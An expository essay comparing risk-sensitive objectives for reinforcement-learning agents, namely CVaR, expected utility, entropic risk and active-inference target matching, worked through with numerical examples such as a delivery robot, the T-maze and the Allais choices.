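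If a return is 20 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and α = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases consists of all the −10s and an equal number of 20s, so its mean is 5. The formula gives the same value at the best threshold, b = 20, where the average shortfall is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and 20 − 3/0.2 = 5. Other thresholds give less, such as −5 at b = 0 and −35 at b = 30.

Many papers define CVaR as the mean of the returns below VaR, which works for continuous distributions but not for this one. The mean of the returns strictly below 20 is −10, and the mean of those at or below 20 is 17. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to cases like this, which are common because practical models often use a list of scenarios or a finite sample.

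Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret b as an amount the decision maker consumes today against an uncertain future income. For CVaR, income above b adds no value, and each unit of shortfall below b subtracts 1/α units, or 20 units when α = 0.05. CVaR is the value the decision maker gets from the best choice of b.

The formula is useful in practice mainly because, for any fixed b, the expression in braces is the average of a function of the return. A program can therefore search for the best policy and threshold together. For investment portfolios with a finite list of scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers routinely solve even when it is large. In an MDP, the shortfall depends on the return of the whole episode, which makes planning harder.

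### Expected shortfall in bank rules

The most prominent adopter of CVaR is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for the capital that banks must hold against losses. Banks call the measure expected shortfall. The committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains why it replaced VaR in the rules. VaR "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability", so banks had an incentive to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but disastrous in rare ones.

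The new rules replace value at risk (VaR) at the 1 percent level with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5 percent of losses. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean. For distributions with fatter tails, expected shortfall is larger. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the standard that covers banks' own risk models, requires banks to calculate expected shortfall daily. They must calibrate it to the worst 12 months for their current portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007.

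A coherent measure rewards diversification, but it relies on a model to estimate how much diversification there is. Holding several positions offers little protection if they all lose value together. According to the explanatory note, the diversification effects that banks had estimated from historical data disappeared in the financial crisis. The regulators' rules therefore average two calculations, one that allows diversification across classes of risk and one that adds up the classes. Where market data are too sparse, banks must run a stress test instead of using expected shortfall.

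The rule is also limited to trading desks that use internal models, while other desks follow a standard method based on prescribed shocks. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that even a planned reform of the rules would bring only a small increase in the use of internal models. The rule makes tail risk expensive by requiring banks to hold more capital as that risk grows, but it does not specify what they should maximise, so they can pursue profit within that limit.

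### Three ways to use CVaR in reinforcement learning

A designer can maximise CVaR, maximise the mean subject to a limit on CVaR, or maximise a weighted sum of the two. The delivery robot's four policies show how the results differ.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road; steady if on time, shortcut if late | 7.4 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Main road; always steady | 6.8 | 2 | 4 |
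| Back road; shortcut | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Back road; steady | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Keramati and colleagues search directly for the policy with the highest CVaR. They tested this on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes and HIV, and on deciding when to replace a machine. For the delivery robot, α = 0.1 selects the policy of driving steadily on the back road, which earns 4 every time. With α = 0.3, the robot chooses the policy with the highest mean, which loses one parcel in ten. The two policies tie at α = 0.2, where both have a CVaR of 4. Even if the meaning of α is plain, a designer hesitating between 0.15 and 0.25 is therefore choosing between the steady policy and the one that loses parcels.

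A robot that picks its policy at random never achieves a higher CVaR than it would with the best of those policies. For any fixed threshold, the score of a random mixture is the average of its policies' scores, so even at the mixture's best threshold, its CVaR cannot exceed the average of the policies' separate CVaRs. A robot that maximises CVaR therefore gains nothing from the varied behaviour that a target-matching agent can produce on purpose.

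With a limit, the designer sets the worst acceptable tail in units of reward, and the agent maximizes its mean reward within that limit. If CVaR at α = 0.1 must be at least 2, the best policy in the table is the back road with the shortcut, which has a mean of 7. Randomizing between policies can now help. If the limit is 3, only the last policy in the table meets it, with a mean of 4, but a robot that uses the first policy on a random quarter of its trips and the last policy on the rest has a CVaR of exactly 3 and a mean of 4.85. The agent gains nothing from being safer than the limit requires, and no policy can meet a limit above 4.

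The weighted sum is

(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR.

The weight w sets how much mean return the agent will give up to improve its tail. At α = 0.1, the robot uses the first policy when w is below 1/6, the back road with the shortcut when w is between 1/6 and 0.6, and the back road with steady driving when w is above 0.6. A weighted sum always has a solution, but w is harder to explain to an outsider than a limit.

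In all three cases, CVaR protects only against losses that show up in the reward. It still misses the lost parcels, because the toll saved on the back road masks them.

### Tail risk in human choices

People may weigh the tail too. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, looked for signs of this in existing data from the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. On each of 200 trials, a participant first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to one of two screens with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. The participant then picks one of two coloured squares, which may give a reward. Each square's chance of giving a reward drifts over time, so the participant becomes uncertain about squares they haven't tried for a while.

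Gagne and Dayan fitted two models to the choices of 792 people. In both, the participant learns by trial and error how good each square is. In the first model, the participant chooses by the estimated mean. In the second, the participant also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and chooses by CVaR, with a separate α for each person.

The CVaR model fitted slightly better on average, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. It was the better model for 40.2 percent of participants. For many of them, the improvement was large and the fitted α was below 0.2, which suggests strong risk aversion in a game with tiny stakes.

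The CVaR model also offers a different explanation for why participants often stay with an option that has stopped paying. The usual models attribute this to slow learning or repetition. In the CVaR model, participants stay partly because the alternative is more uncertain. Gagne and Dayan simulated agents whose usual option stopped paying after the seventh trial. The agent that went by the mean switched on trial 10, while increasingly risk-averse agents switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. When the researchers fitted the mean-based model to simulated risk-averse choices, the fit wrongly indicated slow learning and a tendency to repeat choices. Some real tendency to repeat remained in the human data under either model.

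The result is modest support for CVaR in particular. The mean-based model described most people better, and the task has no rare disasters, since every trial pays either one reward or nothing. If participants knew each square's chance of paying, CVaR would never rank a square with a lower chance above one with a higher chance. The model therefore detects aversion to not knowing the chances, though Gagne and Dayan say that their measure mixes this with aversion to risk.

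The task also cannot easily distinguish CVaR from other cautious rules. The learning model is a form of Kalman filter, which treats each estimate as a bell curve, and for a bell curve CVaR is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. At the second step, any rule that marks down uncertain squares in this way would fit about as well. The data show that many people give up some average reward to avoid uncertainty, but not that a designer ought to build the same preference into a machine.

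### What happens above the quantile

CVaR does not depend on returns above the α-quantile, which is the obvious objection to it. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) raises this objection with an example of two plans. The first skips a protective investment and returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The second pays for protection and returns 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the first plan has a CVaR of −100 and the second has a CVaR of 7, so the second is much better by CVaR, although its mean return is lower (18.7 against 26).

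Many people would agree with that choice, but the unprotected plan's CVaR would still be −100 if the plan returned 40,000 instead of 40 when it went well. The free lottery ticket from earlier is a milder case of the same problem. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is zero, so an agent that maximises CVaR is indifferent between keeping the ticket and throwing it away. Mirzanejad and colleagues say that CVaR therefore violates first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that shifting probability from worse results to better ones should raise the score. It violates only the strict version of this principle, since such a shift can leave CVaR unchanged but can never lower it.

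One reply is to maximize a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights and α = 0.1, each outcome in the worst tenth counts for 5.5 times its probability, and every other outcome counts for half its probability. Improving the best outcomes therefore always raises the objective, so the agent keeps the lottery ticket.

A more general reply is to average CVaR over several levels:

S(X) = w₁ CVaR_α₁(X) + w₂ CVaR_α₂(X) + …,

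where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Scores of this kind, including those that average over a continuous range of levels, are called spectral measures. They are all coherent, and in all of them a worse result counts at least as much per unit of probability as a better one. The weighted sum is the special case with two levels, α and 1. Gagne and Dayan point out that the same class follows from adding two further requirements to the coherence axioms.

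Mirzanejad and colleagues use a measure of this type. They rank the results from best to worst and square the cumulative probabilities before calculating each result's weight. For the unprotected plan, the good result has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81 and the bad one has a weight of 0.19, which gives a score of 13.4. The protected plan again scores higher, at 17.4. The score is the average result of the worse of two independent episodes. It is also a spectral measure that uses every CVaR level, with weights proportional to α.

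These replies lose some of the original appeal. The designer has to choose a whole set of weights instead of one number, and a large enough gain can again make up for a bad tail. If the unprotected plan returned 40,000 when it went well, its score under the squared ranks would be about 32,400, far above the protected plan's, although it would still end at −100 one time in ten. A designer who would not accept that tail for any gain needs a limit on CVaR instead.

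## The case for an ordinary utility function

A third position keeps the average and changes what the agent averages. If a return of −100 would ruin the owner, it should be assigned a value lower than −100. If every unit of loss counts double, the unprotected plan scores 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16 and the protected one scores 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 220 = 17.6, so an agent that maximizes the average now chooses the protected plan. Unlike a CVaR agent's score, its score still depends on whether the good result is 40 or 40,000.

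A function that turns outcomes into such numbers is a utility function, and its average is the expected utility. Schmeidler and Wakker, in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to resolve the St Petersburg paradox. In the paradox, a casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays 2 ducats if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 ducat to the mean payoff, so the mean is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. If utility is the logarithm of the payoff, the game is worth the same as a sure 4 ducats.

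### The independence axiom

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions ranks them by the average of some utility function. The conditions are:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, though the answer may be indifference.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
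- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

The utility function is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit, like a temperature scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains computer-checked proofs of the theorem.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with an example. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same probability of landing heads. Both coins give you chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives you an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires you to choose the apple coin, whatever that probability is, because your choice only matters on heads, where you are again choosing between an apple and a banana.

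Defenders of the axiom regard a violation as a fault because it makes people want to undo their own plans. Someone who prefers apples but picks the banana coin will want to swap as soon as it lands heads, and would pay to do so, even though their plan already allowed for heads.

Both of the earlier objectives break the independence axiom. Independence implies that a mixture cannot be better than all of its parts, but the target-matching objective ranks the music player's mix of jazz and folk above either one alone. CVaR breaks the axiom because the best threshold b changes with the lottery. If b is fixed, CVaR's formula is an expected utility that is flat above b, so a designer who likes CVaR's caution but wants to keep independence could fix b in advance.

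*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) defends entropy bonuses by applying the axiom only to randomness that comes from the environment. An agent can then value randomness in its own choices without being inconsistent. This defense doesn't cover bonuses for the environment's randomness, such as the one that led the on-time delivery robot to take the shortcut.

### From utility to reward

A reinforcement learning agent collects rewards step by step, so it needs more than a utility for the final result. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out the exact assumptions this hypothesis requires.

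The four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history so far. The reward for each step is then the resulting change in utility, but the agent might need to remember everything. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. They prove that a suitable reward and discount exist exactly when all five axioms hold.

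The fifth axiom excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose utility is the square root of the total return. The agent prefers a sure 4 to a fair gamble on 0 or 14 (expected utility 2 against 1.87). If it has already collected 100, it prefers the gamble (10.34 against 10.20), because the same stakes matter less to a richer agent. No reward that ignores the past can produce both choices. The usual fix is to add the reward collected so far to the state, a form of state augmentation.

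Bowling and colleagues offer the same cure for a case where I think the fault lies deeper.

An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the objective penalises variance heavily enough, the best policy is to choose whichever reward it did not receive first, so that the total is always 1. Adding the reward so far to the state lets the agent carry out this policy. But the variance penalty violates the independence axiom, and an agent with any increasing utility function over total reward would always choose 1.

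Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a hard limit on the average of another can also violate both independence and continuity. A designer who would accept no gain in exchange for crossing a limit has a goal that no single reward can express.

### Exponential utility and entropic risk

One family of cautious utilities needs no memory of past rewards:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−θx)) / θ,

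where θ > 0 sets the aversion to risk. Economists measure risk aversion by how sharply the utility function bends, −u″/u′, and here that equals θ at every level of wealth. The sure return that the agent values equally with a gamble X is the entropic risk,

ER(X) = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θX)] ≈ E[X] − (θ/2) Var(X),

where the approximation holds for small θ.

For the late delivery robot, the shortcut pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. At θ = 0.1 it is worth −10 ln(0.5 + 0.5e^(−1)) = 3.80, close to the approximate value of 3.75. At θ = 1 it is worth only 0.69, but the approximation gives −7.5, which is lower than the worst possible result of 0. Steady driving earns a late robot 2, so a mildly risk-averse robot (θ = 0.1) takes the shortcut and a strongly risk-averse one (θ = 1) does not.

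Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit Ronald Howard and James Matheson with bringing this criterion to MDPs in 1972. Their method works because the exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product. The agent can still work backwards from the end, using

W(s) = min over actions a of [ e^(−θ r(s, a)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ],

with W = 1 at the end. The link to the fifth axiom is a line of algebra:

1 − e^(−θ(r + x)) = (1 − e^(−θr)) + e^(−θr) (1 − e^(−θx)).

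A step with reward r contributes a new reward of 1 − e^(−θr) and discounts everything after it by a factor of e^(−θr). If no reward is negative, this factor never exceeds 1 and all five axioms hold.

| Policy | Mean | Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road; steady if on time, shortcut if late | 7.4 | 7.01 | 4.32 | 2.30 |
| Main road; always steady | 6.8 | 6.48 | 4.86 | 3.60 |
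| Back road; shortcut | 7 | 5.80 | 3.37 | 2.69 |
| Back road; steady | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For θ between about 0.33 and 0.79, the robot takes the main road and always drives steadily. No value of α makes a CVaR agent choose that policy. This policy loses no parcels and gives up only 0.6 of the mean, so many owners would probably like it best.

The drawback is that θ depends on the unit of reward, while α does not. At θ = 0.1, multiplying the shortcut's stakes by ten raises its value only from 3.80 to 6.93, so the value is not positively homogeneous. But the merchant facing bankruptcy would not want that property.

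### Meeting a target without matching it

Utility functions can also describe targets. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, consider an agent that wants the best chance of reaching a target T whose value is uncertain. If T is independent of the agent's returns, that chance is

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) P(T ≤ x),

which is the average of the function U(x) = P(T ≤ x). The agent is therefore maximising an expected utility. Conversely, one can rescale any bounded, increasing utility (with a mild continuity condition) to run from 0 to 1 and read it as the distribution of a target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to problems where the probabilities are the agent's own judgements.

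Suppose the target is equally likely to be 5 or 15. A sure 10 meets it half the time. A fair gamble on 5 or 20 meets it three times in four, because the 5 is enough half the time and the 20 is always enough. A sure 15 always meets it. A target-matching agent would instead try to produce 5 and 15 equally often, and a sure 15 would have a divergence of ln 2 from its target distribution. A designer can therefore use a target without using a divergence or penalising an agent for beating the target.

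A risk-averse utility function, which flattens out as returns grow, corresponds to a target that is most likely to be low. For returns of zero or more, the function 1 − e^(−θx) gives the probability of meeting an exponentially distributed target with mean 1/θ. At θ = 1 the delivery robot's target averages 1, so a return of 4 almost always meets it, and raising the return to 8 adds very little utility. A target that is most likely to lie near the status quo gives an S-shaped utility, which is risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses.

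The equivalence fails if the target is linked to the returns. Suppose the gamble pays 20 when the target is 15 and 5 when the target is 5, so it always succeeds. If it instead pays 20 when the target is 5 and 5 when the target is 15, it succeeds half the time. The returns have the same distribution in both cases, so any utility function of the return alone gives them the same expected utility. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who needs a higher return when inflation is high, and suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world.

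### Changing −1000 to −1001

Da Costa and colleagues object that the choice of numbers in a utility function is arbitrary. In their version of the T-maze, one upper arm pays $1000 per step and the other costs the same amount. A cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. Reading the cue first earns $1000 for certain. Trying an arm first earns $2000 or nothing, with equal probability, because an agent that picks the wrong arm can switch and recover its loss. A reward maximiser is indifferent between the two, whereas the paper's active inference agent reads the cue.

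Da Costa and colleagues grant that a small change to the rewards removes the difference. With a loss of $1001 in the bad arm, trying an arm first yields $999.50 on average, so a reward maximiser reads the cue. (They also charge $1 for staying in the middle, which is unnecessary if the agent plans both moves.) But they argue that nothing settles whether the loss should be $1001 or $1005. The choice doesn't matter in the maze, but in a complex environment it could change behaviour in unexpected ways. They would rather keep the true reward and build caution into the objective.

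Their question has an answer, at least in principle. With a loss of 1001, the agent would pay up to 50 cents for the cue, and with a loss of 1005, it would pay up to $2.50. A designer who knows what the cue is worth can therefore work out the loss. Utilities in general come from similar questions. In the standard one, which Bordley and LiCalzi describe, a person gives the probability p at which they are indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of x is p. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that builds a reward and a discount from such break-even points. Finding these points is laborious and relies on people giving consistent answers.

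Choosing a target distribution takes the same kind of judgement. Da Costa and colleagues set their agent's preferences, as log-probabilities, to 1000, 0 and −1000. With these numbers, the divergence does not favour the cue, because both first moves have the same entropy (each leads to two equally likely paths), the same average log-preference of 1000, and no ambiguity. To make the agent cautious, the designer would have to make the bad arm less probable in the target, for instance by changing −1000 to −1001.

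*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. A paraglider can try for a 1 km mountain with a 0.6 chance of success or a 1.5 km mountain with a 0.4 chance, and ends up in a chasm if the attempt fails. Both options have a mean height of 0.6 km and the same entropy, so an active inference agent with a target built from the heights is indifferent between them. An agent whose utility is the square root of the height chooses the safer mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60 compared with 0.49 for the other. Such a utility also makes the agent read the cue in the maze. Kuhn calls this approach well studied and principled, in contrast to an ad hoc bonus.

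In the maze, a CVaR agent reads the cue at any α below 1, with no change to the rewards. The exact α matters as little there as the exact size of the loss. But for the delivery robot, the choice between an α of 0.15 and 0.25 determined whether it lost parcels, and there is no principled way to make that choice either.

### The Allais choices

Another objection is that sensible people reject the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais made this case in 1953, and LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, reports a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested:

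| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2400 for certain | 2500 (0.33), 2400 (0.66), 0 (0.01) | Option 1 (82%) |
| Second choice | 2400 (0.34), 0 (0.66) | 2500 (0.33), 0 (0.67) | Option 2 (83%) |

If the utility of 0 is set to zero, the first majority choice implies that 0.34 u(2400) is greater than 0.33 u(2500). The second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both. The second pair is the first with a 66 percent chance of 2400 removed from both options, and under independence that change should make no difference.

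Rank-dependent preferences can fit both choices, because they weight each result by its rank among the possible results as well as by its probability. The weighted sum of mean and CVaR is an example. With α = 0.05 and a weight of 0.1 on CVaR, the first gamble scores 2360, less than the sure 2400. In the second choice both options have a CVaR of zero, so the one with the higher mean scores higher. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes judging a choice by its worst outcome alone as an extreme form of rank-dependent weighting. John Rawls used that rule to argue for a society that puts its worst-off members first.

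It is less clear that a designer should copy the Allais choices. Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them, and the choices may be mistakes. People's preference for certainty also reverses when they face losses. LiCalzi reports that 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4000 to a certain loss of 3000. A CVaR agent would accept the certain loss, so these experiments don't clearly support tail-risk objectives.

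LiCalzi's explanation is that a sure offer of 2400 raises a person's target. If the target would otherwise be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2500, a 27 percent chance that it moves to 2400 is enough to produce the first majority choice. A defender of expected utility can similarly treat getting nothing after turning down a sure 2400 as worse than just getting nothing. Independence then still holds, but the reward has to depend on what the agent turned down as well as on what it got.

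## Does matching a target avoid bad outcomes?

Da Costa and colleagues recommend active inference for making safe decisions. They argue that an agent that minimises the divergence from its preferred paths will avoid the paths it disfavours, which they say matters in robot-assisted surgery. But the "risk" that such an agent minimises is only this divergence. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the theory to AI governance, uses "risk" in the same sense. Whether a low divergence goes with few disasters is a separate question, which a small example is enough to test.

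### A gamble that beats a sure gain

Suppose an episode can return −10, 0, 10 or 20, and the designer sets target probabilities of 0.01, 0.19, 0.60 and 0.20 for these returns. The −10 is unwanted, but the designer allows it 1 percent of the time because no policy is perfect.

| Policy | KL divergence from the target | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0 | 9.9 | −1 |
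| 10 for certain | 0.511 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 (0.9), 0 (0.1) | 1.289 | 18 | 0 |
| 20 (0.9), −10 (0.1) | 1.584 | 17 | −10 |
| 20 for certain | 1.609 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 for certain | 1.661 | 0 | 0 |

A guaranteed return of 20 has the highest mean and CVaR but ranks second to last by divergence. The matching agent even prefers a gamble that never returns more than 20 and loses 10 with probability 0.1, which clearly violates monotonicity.

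The divergence has a utility part and an entropy part, and the preference for the gamble comes from the entropy part. The utility part, the average of ln p, is −1.609 for the sure 20 and −1.909 for the gamble, so it penalizes the gamble for its crashes by 0.300. But the gamble also gets an entropy bonus of 0.325 for being unpredictable, which is slightly larger than the penalty.

This gamble only narrowly beats the sure 20. If the designer had set the target probability of −10 at only 0.7 percent, the sure 20 would have scored better than this gamble, but still worse than one with fewer crashes. If an agent can mix only 20 and −10, its best mixture has them in the same ratio as the target, which in the table means crashing 4.8 percent of the time. As long as the target gives a crash any probability above zero, some rate of crashing scores better than never crashing. At a target probability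 of one in a million, the best rate is about five in a million, which most designers could accept. A target probability of exactly zero removes this fault, but it makes the penalty infinite for any policy that might crash, however rarely, so the objective no longer distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one.

CVaR also has a fault in the same table. It scores a sure 0 the same as a 90 percent chance of 20 (with 0 otherwise), for the same reason that it was indifferent to the free lottery ticket. The divergence sensibly ranks the chance of 20 higher. But a tie-breaker such as the mean would fix CVaR's indifference, whereas the matching agent's fault is that it prefers the worse of two policies.

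### Too good and too steady

With bell curves one can see both faults in a formula. If the agent's returns have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the target has mean m and standard deviation s, then

KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2.

The mean enters only through its squared distance from m, so overshooting by 4 costs exactly as much as falling short by 4. The spread has its best value at σ = s, and the divergence rises on either side of it. CVaR at α = 0.1, by contrast, is μ − 1.755σ. It always goes up with the mean and down with the spread. Take a target with mean 10 and standard deviation 4:

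| Agent's mean | Agent's standard deviation | KL divergence | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.32 | 6.5 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.81 | −4.0 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.82 | 10.5 |

The last policy has a higher mean than the target and half its spread, yet its divergence is the worst of the six, worse than that of a policy whose returns average 10 and vary widely. The divergence penalizes a mean above the target as much as one equally far below it. That would be right for body temperature or grid frequency, but a higher return is better by definition.

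One solution is to set a target that no policy can reach. With a target mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is roughly half the average squared distance of the return from 30, and the last policy moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But the objective is now effectively an expected utility, with a quadratic utility function that peaks at 30. It also penalises risk only mildly. At a mean of 10, doubling the standard deviation from 4 to 8 is as bad as losing 1.2 units of mean return, while under CVaR it would take 7 more units of mean return to offset the same change. The target also no longer describes the behaviour the designer expects, which was a large part of its appeal.

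### The T-maze again

The main published argument that matching makes an agent risk-averse uses a T-maze, where the agent chooses between a sure $1000 for reading the cue first and an even chance of $2000 or nothing. Da Costa and colleagues explain in words that their agent reads the cue because this is safer than entering an arm that may hold the punishment. Kuhn re-examined the maze and did not dispute this explanation.

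The calculation below, which appears in neither paper, shows why the two first moves tie. A state consists of the agent's location and the side that holds the money. As before, the target's log-probability for a state is the money the agent receives per step in that state, up to a constant.

| Plan | Money on the left | Money on the right | Average log-preference | Entropy of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
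| Read the cue, then go to the money | 0 + 1000 | 0 + 1000 | 1000 | ln 2 |
| Go left, then go to the money | 1000 + 1000 | −1000 + 1000 | 1000 | ln 2 |

The cue plan has a certain payoff, but its entropy is ln 2 because the money may be on either side and the state records which. Both plans therefore have a divergence of −1000 − ln 2 plus the same constant. Their divergences are also equal when summed step by step instead of computed over whole paths. However, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1000 for the cue plan and 0 for the direct plan.

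The agent may not be planning adaptively, because the standard expected free energy scores only fixed sequences of actions, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out. With four locations and two moves, there are 16 sequences. In all of them, each step in a top arm gains or loses 1000 with equal probability, so the average log-preference is zero, and the entropy is always ln 2. All 16 therefore tie, including staying in the middle for both steps. If the preferences are over observations instead of states, the information gain makes staying in the middle score worse, but it does not favor the cue over the arms or the arms over the cue.

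Several modelling choices would break the tie, and not all of them favour the cue:

- Suppose the target covers only the money received. The cue plan then has a single possible result and zero entropy, while the direct plan keeps its ln 2. The matching agent prefers the gamble, and would pay up to 69 cents to take it.
- Suppose the arms give noisy observations. Every step in an arm then adds ambiguity, and the direct plan spends two steps in the arms where the cue plan spends one. The agent reads the cue, but out of a dislike of noise. A noisy cue would push it the other way.
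- Suppose the log-preferences bend, so that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. The agent reads the cue, as it did when the loss was $1001.

The theory does not settle whether the target should be over states or observations. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) list four formulations of the objective in current use, with separate versions for each kind of target. They can derive all four from one definition only by restricting which preferences over observations an agent may have.

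An older version of the maze traps the agent in whichever arm it enters first. Supporters of active inference had reported that a reward maximiser does badly there because it places no value on information. Kuhn points out that the gamble has a mean of zero in this version, while the cue plan guarantees a gain. Even a risk-neutral agent therefore reads the cue, so this version can't be used to measure attitudes to risk.

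### Reward-built and hand-drawn targets

Both ways of choosing a target seem to have drawbacks. A target built from the reward produces an agent that is risk-neutral about the reward and, unless the target includes the environment's own probabilities, favours unpredictable results. A target specified by hand can express caution, but it can also penalise success.

Kuhn reaches the first half of this from economics, starting with an agent that maximises expected utility but can deliberate only a limited amount. Kuhn shows that in an MDP, this agent minimises its divergence from a target built from exp(utility). It behaves like an active inference agent with a target built from the reward only if its utility is linear in reward, meaning that it is risk-neutral. Active inference agents could also be given nonlinear utilities. Kuhn doubts that this fits with the theory's intended derivation of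 behaviour from physics, but that need not matter for engineering purposes.

A hand-drawn target can be less awkward than the one in the first table. If the designer gives the returns −10, 0, 10 and 20 probabilities that rise with the return (0.001, 0.049, 0.25 and 0.70), the sure 20 has a divergence of 0.36, against 0.69 for the gamble with crashes and 1.39 for a sure 10. This restores the sensible order. But a policy that matches the target exactly has a divergence of zero, so it still beats one that always returns 20, even though it returns less than 20 three times in ten and crashes once in a thousand episodes. The more probability the designer moves to the best return, the less this matters, and the closer the agent comes to maximising the average of ln p, an ordinary expected utility. So I think the problem is real but less serious than it looks, because a careful designer can get cautious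 behaviour out of a divergence, mostly by making it act like a utility function.

Care is needed because probabilities are a misleading scale on which to express horror. A designer who gives an outcome a target probability of one in a million probably feels that they have been strict. If the agent nevertheless produces that outcome 1 percent of the time, ten thousand times too often, the outcome adds

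0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) = 0.092

to the divergence (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In the first table an agent paid 0.511 for returning a harmless 10 every time. Tightening the target to one in a billion raises the penalty only to 0.161. For a 1 percent chance of disaster to cost a full nat, the target probability would have to be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

The logarithm also doesn't depend on how bad an outcome is, except through the target the designer chose. If a policy returns 10 in 99 percent of episodes and −1000 in the rest, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −91, and it would be −991 if the loss were 10,000. A target built from the reward does scale with the loss, since exp(R/λ) gives larger losses smaller probabilities. A designer who sets the probabilities by hand is unlikely to choose one as small as 10⁻⁴⁶.

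### Plans the agent has never tried

So far the agent has known what its policies lead to. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) studied agents that have to learn what their moves do. The agents start in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and should reach the bottom right corner. Moves always have the same effect. An agent considers all 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the goal.

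Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds of target, training ten agents with each for 200 episodes. A "hard" target puts nearly all its probability on one square, and a "soft" target spreads it according to distance from the goal. Either can stay the same throughout the episode or change at every step to lead the agent along a route. The paper calls changing the target in this way goal shaping.

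With a hard target for every step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Soft targets for every step worked nearly as well, with occasional failures. Agents with a single fixed target learned more slowly. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered, and from then on at least 60 percent reached the goal in most episodes. Without shaping, soft targets did very slightly better than hard ones.

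The divergence term itself caused the drop. Torresan and colleagues found that it gave low (good) scores to failing plans that the agents had rarely tried. This happens because a spread-out prediction is closer to a peaked target than a confident prediction with its peak in the wrong place.

For illustration, suppose the target gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The penalty is ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 for certainly being on a wrong square, ln(1/0.92) = 0.08 for certainly being on the goal, and 1.91 for having no idea which of the nine squares one will be on. The agent adds up these penalties over four steps. A familiar route that crosses three wrong squares before reaching the goal totals 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9, while four steps of complete ignorance total 7.6. The agent therefore prefers a plan it knows nothing about to one it knows will succeed. If each step has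 its own target, the familiar route totals only 0.33 and the agent strongly prefers it, which fits the results.

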